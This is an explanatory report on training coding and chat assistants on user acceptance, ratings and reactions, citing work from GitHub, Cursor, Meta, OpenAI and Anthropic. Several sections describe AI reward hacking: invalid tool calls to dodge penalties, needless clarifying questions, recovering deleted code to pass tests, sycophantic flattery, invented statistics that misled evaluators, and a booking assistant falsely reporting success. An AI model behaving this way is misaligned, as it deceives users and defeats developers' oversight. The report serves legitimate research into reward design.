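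Reviewers may still accept or reject changes for reasons other than whether they work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code. The best predictor of a merge was how the project had treated agents' earlier pull requests. Fixes that removed code were also merged more often than fixes that added it. The study detected no difference between merged and rejected fixes in their tests or accompanying speed measurements, though it could have missed a small difference.

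*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) examined whether high merge rates lead to better projects over time by comparing projects before and after they adopted Cursor with projects that had not adopted it. According to Xia and Miller's summary, development sped up temporarily across the 807 projects studied, but code complexity and warnings from automatic checks rose and stayed higher.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figure counts developers who had done this at least once, so it doesn't measure how often it happens. Developers who read code carefully reported fewer such bugs, so their acceptances are probably a more reliable signal of code quality than acceptances from all developers.

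### Bugs learned from public code

A model can produce a common bug without having learned from its users. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 546 bugs that programmers had fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code above the faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared the first line it wrote with the buggy and fixed versions.

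One of the bugs was in a function that compares two shapes, p1 and p2. The programmer wrote a line for p1 and then a similar line for p2, but left "p1" in the second. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. On average, the models wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and their other lines matched neither version well. Of the buggy lines, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o. GPT-4 correctly completed 12.27% of the lines where the historical bugs had occurred, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines.

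The models may have memorised the old versions, which are still in the projects' public histories, or they may have made the mistake independently, since repeating "p1" is an easy error when continuing a pattern. The researchers compared text without running the code, so they may have misjudged some lines that were written differently but worked. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

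Neither explanation involves acceptance. The open models in the test, such as StarCoder2, learned from public code, not from completions users had accepted. But training on acceptance can change how common an inherited bug becomes. Suppose a model writes "p1" and "p2" equally often in that line, and users accept the wrong version 32% of the time and the right one 30%, because few of them look closely. With the KL penalty used in earlier examples (β = 0.05), one round of training raises the wrong version's share from 50% to 60%. If the editor warns that p2 is never used, and acceptance of the wrong version drops to 20%, the same training instead cuts its share from 50% to 12%.

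Errors learned from public code are becoming harder to separate from errors learned from user acceptance. In the public projects that Baumann and colleagues studied, agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines. If users accept an agent's bug and publish it, a later model can learn the bug from public code even if the model's developer never trains on acceptance signals.

### GitHub's change of target

GitHub added accepted-and-retained characters to Copilot's targets because acceptance rate alone could favour short, simple suggestions. For example, suppose users accept an 8-character completion half the time and always keep it, and accept an 80-character one 30% of the time and keep 70% of what they accept. The short completion has the higher acceptance rate, but it adds an average of 4 retained characters each time it appears, while the long one adds 16.8.

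The new measure has its own bias towards length. GitHub reports that an early version of its reinforcement learning "over-optimized for longer completions" and added too many comments, the notes in code that a computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking and doesn't explain which part of the reward caused it, but any reward that grows with the amount of text would have this effect. If the 80-character completion gained a 40-character comment and acceptance fell from 30% to 28%, the average number of retained characters would rise from 16.8 to 23.5. A user in a hurry has little reason to delete a comment, because it can't stop the code from running.

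GitHub dealt with the problem by limiting comments and penalizing unnecessary ones. This was possible because people could see what was wrong and a program can count comments. To penalize code that mishandles leap years, somebody would first have to know about the fault.

Counting the characters users keep, instead of how often they accept, can also change which version of the calendar function scores higher. Users accepted the wrong version 40% of the time and the correct one 35%. If the wrong version has 200 characters and the correct one 240, and users keep everything they accept, the correct version averages 84 kept characters per suggestion and the wrong one 80. The correct version scores higher only because handling leap years takes more code. If a bug made the code longer, counting characters would favour the version with the bug.

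Users accepted and kept 20% more characters from the resulting model, and the acceptance rate was 12% higher. Its latency was also 35% lower, which alone can raise acceptance. GitHub tests candidate models on projects with good unit tests, so correctness has some influence on which ones it releases, but it has not published a comparison of bugs in accepted code before and after the change.

GitHub uses acceptance differently for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts the change a programmer will make next. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, but these show only finished changes, and the model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited, and later added reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader. It measures acceptance at the end, when it shows promising versions to a small share of users and compares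 how often they accept or hide suggestions.

| Change from the previous model | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often users accepted a suggestion | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| How often users hid a suggestion | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |
| How often suggestions appeared | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |

If these are relative changes on similar traffic, users accepted about 30% more suggestions in total after the April release, about the same number after May's, and about 4% fewer after November's. The later gains in acceptance rate came as GitHub deliberately showed fewer suggestions, because users had complained of too many interruptions. Between May and November, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models without finding one good enough to replace the May model. Choosing among so many candidates partly by acceptance somewhat favors models that please users, even though the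 grader's scores don't include acceptance. The offline tests limit this effect.

### Composer's live training

Cursor has gone further with Composer by training it directly on users' responses, in the five-hour cycle that it described in March 2026.

*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two ways Cursor measures success. The first is the "Keep Rate", which tracks how much of an agent's changes users keep. The second uses a language model to read the user's next messages for signs of dissatisfaction. A pasted error report counts against the agent, and moving on to the next feature counts strongly in its favour. The error report is excellent evidence because the user has run the code and it failed. Moving on is much weaker evidence, because a programmer who hasn't noticed the leap-year bug would also move on.

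Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic. With the new training, agents' edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest. Cursor did not report the baseline rates, but if users had kept 80% of edits before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 82%. Latency also fell by 10.3%, and a faster agent may annoy users less even if its code is no better. Cursor did not report any measure of bugs.

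### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned two habits that raised its reward without helping users. Both let it avoid being judged on work it was likely to get wrong.

One of Composer's habits was making invalid tool calls on hard tasks, which let it avoid a penalty because Cursor discarded any training example that contained one. Suppose a good result gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. Trying gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call counts as 0 because the example is discarded. An invalid call is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

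Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, trying the task is always at least as good as making a broken call. This fix was harder to apply to long tasks, where one invalid call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction, similar to the self-distillation that uses a user's next message. The program inserts a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake, calculates how the reminder changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model towards the new probabilities for that turn only.

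Composer's other habit was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It learned this because part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous. A well-designed reward would favour asking when the model is unsure and editing when it is likely to be right, just as Cursor's rule for Tab favours showing nothing in the first case and a suggestion in the second. Jackson and colleagues write that because of a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses". Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward until the editing rate stabilised, though it has not published the new formula.

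A retention rate would not have revealed this problem. It might even have risen, because users will keep more of Composer's edits if it edits only when the task is easy.

### Whether users are harder to fool than benchmarks

Jackson and colleagues think users are harder to fool because a model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each attempt to cheat them in effect produces a bug report.

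Models can cheat on benchmarks. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes two tricks a later Cursor model used while training on simulated tasks with tests. In one task, the model recovered the details of a deleted function from data left behind by a type-checking tool. In another, it reconstructed a third-party API, the interface to software that someone else had written, from compiled Java code. But Cursor found these tricks with monitoring tools, and monitoring also caught the needless questions in live use. The comparison is therefore less one-sided than Jackson and colleagues suggest, because engineers who watch a model's behaviour can catch cheating in either setting.

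Users are good at catching failures that get in their way, such as a program that won't start or an agent that keeps asking questions. The argument holds for these failures, and here users have an advantage over a fixed set of tests because they try things that no test author thought of.

User acceptance is a weak signal for defects that surface later. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. *Who Finishes the Job?* looked at fixes to merged pull requests from various agents and found that only half of those that appeared within 30 days came in the first week. This is only a rough guide to Composer, but Cursor could update Composer more than 30 times in a week. If users can't yet tell a sound edit from a flawed one, they accept both equally often, and training won't favor the sound one. If the flawed edit is a little shorter or looks tidier, training will favor it.

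Cursor could wait longer before scoring each edit so that more bugs come to light, but then the training data would no longer be on-policy, meaning generated by the current model. With a new version every five hours, a response scored after 30 days would come from a model 144 versions old. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but will judge a complete result. That should help if users test the result, though a complete result can also contain more unnoticed faults than a single edit.

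Users also seem to be checking less. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, quotes Cursor's own usage report as showing that the share of agents' changes that reached a commit without the user separately accepting them rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% by 16 May. Developers can skip the acceptance step and still read the code in a pull request, so these figures don't establish Gergely's claim in *The Pulse* that around 40% of developers no longer personally check the code. But Cursor (2026) also reports that the median size of pull requests more than doubled after the first week of January, while the number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled. Less review per line would make users easier to fool, and Xia and Miller found a pattern consistent with this. For every 10 percentage points more of its pull requests that a project merged without review, later changes to agents' code were about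 6% more frequent relative to changes to people's code.

### Evidence that acceptance makes a bug more common

No public study has shown that training a model on users' acceptance made a particular common bug more frequent. Guo and colleagues counted common bugs, but their experiment did not involve training on acceptance. GitHub and Cursor have described how they use acceptance and retention, but have not published counts of particular bugs before and after training. The studies of agents' code in public projects cover products from many companies, which may or may not have trained on acceptance, so the higher rate of bug fixes has many other possible causes.

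Acceptance training may also have made most common bugs rarer. Programmers delete a lot of the code they accept, and they must have noticed many of the bugs they delete. The danger is greatest for bugs that look right, run without error messages and fail only on unusual inputs. A fall in obvious bugs could hide a rise in these.

An experiment could show whether learning from users' choices makes bugs more common in a given model's completions. The developer would have the model complete lines with known bugs, like those Guo and colleagues used, many times before and after training on users' accept and reject labels. A second copy of the model would train on the same completions with the labels shuffled at random. If a bug became more common in the first copy but not in the second, the users' choices would be the cause. Outside researchers could run a small version with an open model, but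 only companies such as GitHub and Cursor have the logs to run it at the scale of a real product.

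## Chat assistants trained on user reactions

Programmers often discover bad code when they run it, but someone who asks a chat assistant about history or medicine may never learn that the answer was false. Meta and OpenAI have nevertheless trained assistants on users' heart reactions and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and both have described the results.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

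Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more of these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted which new users would stay. Users whose first-day rate of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The comparison controlled for differences such as how many prompts people sent on the first day, but people who like a product from the start may well both give more hearts and come back.

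Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They used this set to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most people who like a reply presumably don't react to it.

Given a loved and an unloved reply from later conversations, the reward model scored the loved one higher 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in live tests.

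The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgments. The weight of the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit how much the model changed. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

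| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in Love reactions | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe replies to prompts designed to elicit them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

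Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero on this kind of scale is arbitrary. Differences in score are easier to interpret, using the loss function with which such helpfulness models are trained. Under that function, a gap of 0.25 points between two replies corresponds to a predicted chance of about 56% that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one. By that measure, the version with the most Love training was noticeably less helpful but still useful.

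### Cheerful farewells and false facts

The extra farewells arose because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The models learned to close conversations that users had not finished. One answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest Love weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

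Farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. If the extra 2.1% of replies containing "bye" each had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%, but Meta measured a 28% rise. Most of the rise probably came from a change in tone. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

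Han and colleagues' most important finding for popular errors is that the Love reward model seemed "poor at discriminating factual vs. non-factual responses". They concluded that it would probably help only with tone or style. When they read through the loved replies in the training data, they did find factual answers that users seemed to think were correct, but users can also think a false answer is correct.

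The reward model may have missed false answers because hearts depend little on truth, or because it was too small to hold the knowledge needed to recognise them. In either case, it could predict hearts very well without reliably penalising false statements. The paper does not report the factual accuracy of the three versions, so the test does not show whether the 28% gain came with more errors. The paper recommends using the Love score only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

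### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

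OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (which lets the model draw on a user's earlier chats) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the problem once they were combined.

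One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A new reward can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.10 points higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.40 points higher. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher overall by 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.05. If they make up 25%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.025. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights or compares versions trained with and without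 the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test against the old one seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

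The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result would be likely whether the answers had improved or only become more pleasing.

OpenAI changed its release process afterwards, but it did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In the first account, it describes ratings as an established part of how it teaches its models and announces a plan to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users enjoy at first but soon find tiresome. It would help less with answers that users never discover are false, because those users may stay satisfied indefinitely.

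### What Meta later concluded about user signals

Meta reached a more definite view while building chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model. They trained reward models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would reply within ten minutes. They judged these models "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL" (reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh outputs), for several reasons:

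- Users seldom rate a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The researchers connect this with the problem in ChatGPT.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, draw a different mix of positive and negative ratings from others, so a reward model can score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
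- A rating can reflect a user's mood from earlier in the conversation more than the latest reply.

Meta still used predictions of thumbs-up and continued chatting as extra scores for choosing which sample replies to train on, but the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. In a small study, those two predictions also largely matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. User signals can therefore be useful as one source of evidence, even if they are a poor training target.

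Nie and colleagues also found that removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the model. They deleted all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could no longer raise the reward directly. The average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversations used as training prompts. Many of those conversations came from earlier versions of the product, so a new version can pick up an old one's habits even without a reward for them.

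### How much sycophancy comes from approval

The GPT-4o episode fits a common view that models become sycophantic because people prefer agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this view on three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Such models typically go through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training.

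The researchers used three tests. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a math or medical question when the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with the user on politics, philosophy and research on language models. The third checked for excessive validation and vagueness in personal advice.

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In Tülu 3, it raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, but lowered the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 50.9% to 45.1%. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The largest later increase came during OLMo 3's training with rewards that a program could verify, when its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

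These results suggest that human approval is not the only source of sycophancy, but they don't rule it out as a contributor. In all three families, the preferred answers matched the models' internal pattern for sycophancy more closely than the rejected answers did, so the preference data did favor sycophancy. Larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote many of the supervised fine-tuning examples. The open models were also small, and the study did not test training on live users' reactions, so it leaves open whether thumbs ratings made an already agreeable GPT-4o more sycophantic.

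### Tone and content

Meta's experiment mostly found that approval training changed the model's manner, partly because the researchers looked for such changes. Changes in manner alone would make false answers more pleasant but no more common. Other experiments, however, suggest that it is hard to change a model's manner without also changing the content of its answers.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief. The tuning did not use approval ratings, but Meta's Love reward also made replies warmer, so it could plausibly have increased errors too. Meta could check this by giving its three versions a factual test.

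Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness in the same experiment. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two rewards, one based on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to their own prompts, and the other based on people's judgments of similar arguments. Another model wrote programs to solve hard problems and earned its reward when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the simple checks people tend to write.

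The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers and ten students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly raised the share of outputs that were correct. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

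| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training changed much more than tone. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and those for false answers included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious faults that people look for. One faulty program from the trained model passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the evaluator's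 first test.

Evaluators approved more errors even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the increase in approved errors.

After a model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators misjudged 48.2% of its reading answers, up from 40.8% and close to chance. With the other reading reward, they misjudged 58.5%. Their approval was then nearly worthless as a sign of correctness, or worse, so a developer who collected it for another round of training would start with a poorer signal than before. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and the evaluators had limited time. But most people who press a thumbs-up in a chat window probably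 check far less than evaluators who earn a bonus for being right.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that training on ratings from ordinary users can also teach a model false claims while its general test scores stay about the same.

Some evidence suggests that training on user feedback does not always amplify popular errors. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on users' follow-up messages, its score on a test of common misconceptions did not change. But those messages often contained specific complaints, so they carried more information about errors than a heart reaction does.

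### Errors that users cannot see

Users can approve of a false statement because they have no way to check it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes an experiment with an assistant for booking flights and other tickets. The researchers made the booking tool fail every time. The simulated users could see the assistant's messages but not the tool's output, and they tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned an error.

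After several rounds of training on these ratings, the assistant falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This still avoided the bad rating for reporting an error, and the filtering model was less likely to catch it.

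Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from ratings like these, but not how often real people give them. A real traveller would eventually discover the missing ticket, but long after giving the assistant a thumbs-up.

### How users rate conversations that mislead them

In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million real users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some of these, Claude had endorsed a user's theory of persecution or claim to a special spiritual identity. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, was a risk in fewer than one in 1,000 of all the conversations.

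The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall. The pattern was the same across topics, so generous ratings of personal conversations do not fully explain it.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude still had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't really theirs. These users had often expressed regret, for instance after sending a message that Claude had written. The difference may arise because people give lower ratings when they notice a harm, and someone who believes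 something false doesn't see it as a mistake.

The ratings can't show that users approved because of the misleading parts. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. The language model that classified the conversations also made mistakes. But if users generally recognised misleading replies and disliked them, their ratings should have been lower, and the study found that they were higher.

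A reward model does not necessarily copy this preference. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite undue influence and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best replies. Picking more selectively did not reduce the share of problem replies, nor did it raise it much. Anthropic's broader training data may therefore have removed most of the push towards such replies that raw thumbs ratings would give, without pushing the other way.

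### One user's belief and an error most users share

Sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues strictly define it, depends on what a particular user believes. They note that other researchers also count excessive praise and emotional validation, which were prominent in the GPT-4o episode. A popular error, by contrast, doesn't depend on what any one user has said.

The year 2100 will not be a leap year, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but many people remember only the rule about every fourth year. Two faulty assistants would answer a question about 2100 as follows, assuming that the first knows the full rule and departs from it only to agree with the user.

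| What the user believes | Sycophantic assistant | Assistant that has learned the popular error |
|---|---|---|
| States that 2100 is a leap year | Wrong | Wrong |
| States that 2100 is not a leap year | Right | Wrong |
| States no belief | Right | Wrong |

When users prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings can make a model repeat a popular error. Suppose that 80% of users wrongly think 2100 is a leap year, and that users give a thumbs-up to 60% of answers that match their belief and 30% of those that don't. If a user states no belief, the wrong answer earns a thumbs-up 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% of the time, and the right one 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. A model trained on these ratings learns to give the right answer to users who show that they know the correct rule and the wrong answer to everyone else.

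Most of the evidence from real products concerns replies that pleased individual users. OpenAI described how GPT-4o responded to people's feelings and plans, but did not report that any particular false fact had become more common. The conversations Anthropic studied often involved beliefs specific to one person. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to popular errors, because the evaluators had not expressed a view the model could agree with, and most of them still approved its wrong answers.

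A test for sycophancy can miss popular errors. Yang and colleagues tested how models respond to objections, and counted a failure only when a model started with the right answer and then abandoned it. A model that wrongly told every user from the start that 2100 is a leap year could never fail on that question, because it would have no correct answer to abandon.

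## Tying training to correctness

A developer who wants a model to stop saying that 2100 is a leap year needs information that users' ratings don't contain. A calendar library can supply it. For other errors, the information might come from a test, an expert, a later bug report or the few users who know the answer, but each of these sources misses some errors.

### Checking before ranking

The most direct method is to check every output and use acceptance only to choose among those that pass. In an earlier example, a model misspelled "sacrilegious" 40% of the time, and keeping the highest-scoring of four samples raised that to 87%. If a dictionary first removes the misspelled samples, the model trains on a correct spelling whenever at least one of the four is correct, which happens 97% of the time. The developer can skip the remaining cases. Code can be checked with unit tests. Factual answers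 can be compared with a trusted source or run through a factuality checker, a model that looks for evidence for each claim.

If the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and approval, enough approval can outweigh an error. Suppose correctness counts for 0.3 of the reward and approval for 0.7. A wrong answer that 90% of users like scores 0.63, while a correct answer that 40% like scores 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58. Multiplying the two instead, with correctness counted as 1 or 0, makes correctness a constraint. The wrong answer then scores 0 and the correct one 0.4.

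A heavier weight on correctness would also reverse that comparison. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. But the weighted sum still rewards the model for making its wrong answers more pleasing. On a question the model almost never gets right, raising approval of its wrong answers from 40% to 90% gains 0.2 points per answer under the weighted sum and nothing under the constraint.

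*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes an agent that earned separate rewards for its behaviour and for correct answers. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The book's remedy is to give the behavioural rewards only when the answer is correct. It argues that reweighting the rewards would only move the problem elsewhere.

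Human judgment can also act as a check on the tests by catching outputs that cheat them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a correctness check with a second model that scores how closely an output resembles human work. In one coding task, the model being trained easily learned to fool the correctness check, but the second model easily detected the cheating. Adding the two scores still rewarded cheating, while multiplying them gave it no reward. In a bug-fixing task, the choice between adding and multiplying made little difference. The human signal came from written demonstrations, so the result is only indirect evidence about combining tests with user acceptance.

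Multiplying correctness by approval doesn't give correctness complete priority. Suppose a careful style of answering is right 60% of the time and users like half of its correct answers, while a breezy style is right 50% of the time and users like 80% of its correct answers. The products are 0.30 and 0.40, so training favours the less accurate style. A developer can avoid this by giving every correct answer a reward of 1, plus at most 0.1 if users like it. The careful style then averages 0.6 × 1.05 = 0.63 and the breezy one 0.5 × 1.08 = 0.54.

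To constrain training on Meta's Love reactions, Han and colleagues suggest optimising the Love score only where the helpfulness score is high. They expect this would allow "bye" at the natural end of a conversation but not on every turn. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so the Love score alone seems to have ranked the replies to the Love prompts. Even a weighted sum of scores for each reply would have been closer to the proposed constraint. The constraint should reduce needless farewells, but the helpfulness score predicts what annotators prefer, so a false statement that annotators also miss would still pass. Catching popular errors would require a separate check on facts.

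GitHub is moving in a similar direction with Copilot, and lists build and test success among the rewards it is still refining. It also gives a reason to keep human signals: the results of running code are "not always aligned with developer preferences".

### When tests miss errors or enforce them

If nobody tests a leap year, the 28-day function passes and can then beat the correct one on user approval. A test writer who thinks every fourth year is a leap year may even write a test that requires 29 days in February 2100, which rejects the correct function and enforces the popular error. Checks are therefore most useful when they come from a source independent of the people who share the mistake, such as an established calendar library.

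Models can also pass tests without doing the work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind of training task in which an agent deletes a feature from a working project and Composer has to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. The tricks described earlier came from synthetic tasks of this kind. Code recovered from leftover data may well be correct, but rewarding it teaches the model to search for leftovers, which won't help a user who needs a new feature.

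*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested how lenient checkers affect training. The researchers used decisions governed by rules written as code, so a program could determine exactly whether each decision and the reasons for it were right. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a checker that accepted some wrong outputs, while the exact checker scored every output but did not influence training. In every replication, this model earned less true reward than one trained with the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most replications. A second lenient checker did more harm. Leaky code tests did no such harm in the experiments described earlier, so the effect of a lenient checker depends heavily on which wrong outputs it accepts and how easily the model finds them.

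The pass rate can rise while the share of outputs that pass and are correct falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the share of outputs that pass, p, from the share of passing outputs that are wrong, h. The share that is both passing and correct is p(1 − h). Suppose p rises from 50% to 60%. If h rises from 10% to 20%, the share that is both passing and correct increases from 45% to 48%, so training has helped even though more wrong outputs pass. If h rises to 30%, that share falls to 42%. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so a developer needs a stronger check on a sample of the passing outputs to tell which case it has.

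### Waiting for later outcomes

After a user accepts code, a reviewer may reject it, a team may revert it (undo the change), or it may cause an incident, such as a failure in a live service, when it runs on real data. These outcomes can reveal faults that the user could not have seen when they accepted the code.

The main drawback is delay, since the developer has often replaced the model by the time a bug surfaces. One way to address this is to turn each failure into a test that can score the current model's output. For example, a test could check that code returns 29 days for February 2028.

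Later outcomes also depend on how people use the code. Suppose 10% of an assistant's changes to a busy payment page contain a bug, as do 10% of its changes to a settings page that few people open. Within a month, customers expose 80% of the bugs on the payment page and 10% of those on the settings page. The recorded bug rates are then 8% for the payment changes and 1% for the settings changes. A reward computed from these records would favour whatever is typical of code for settings pages. Comparing only changes to the same part of a project removes this distortion. Assigning requests at random to two versions of the model also removes differences in who asked and how hard the task was.

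Teams also revert sound code, for instance when they cancel a feature, and reverting a 500-line change doesn't identify the faulty line. Edit persistence, one of the measures Jackson and colleagues report for Composer, has similar problems. Neither they nor GitHub describes training on reverts or incidents, so it is hard to say how well such training would work at scale.

### Judging in hindsight

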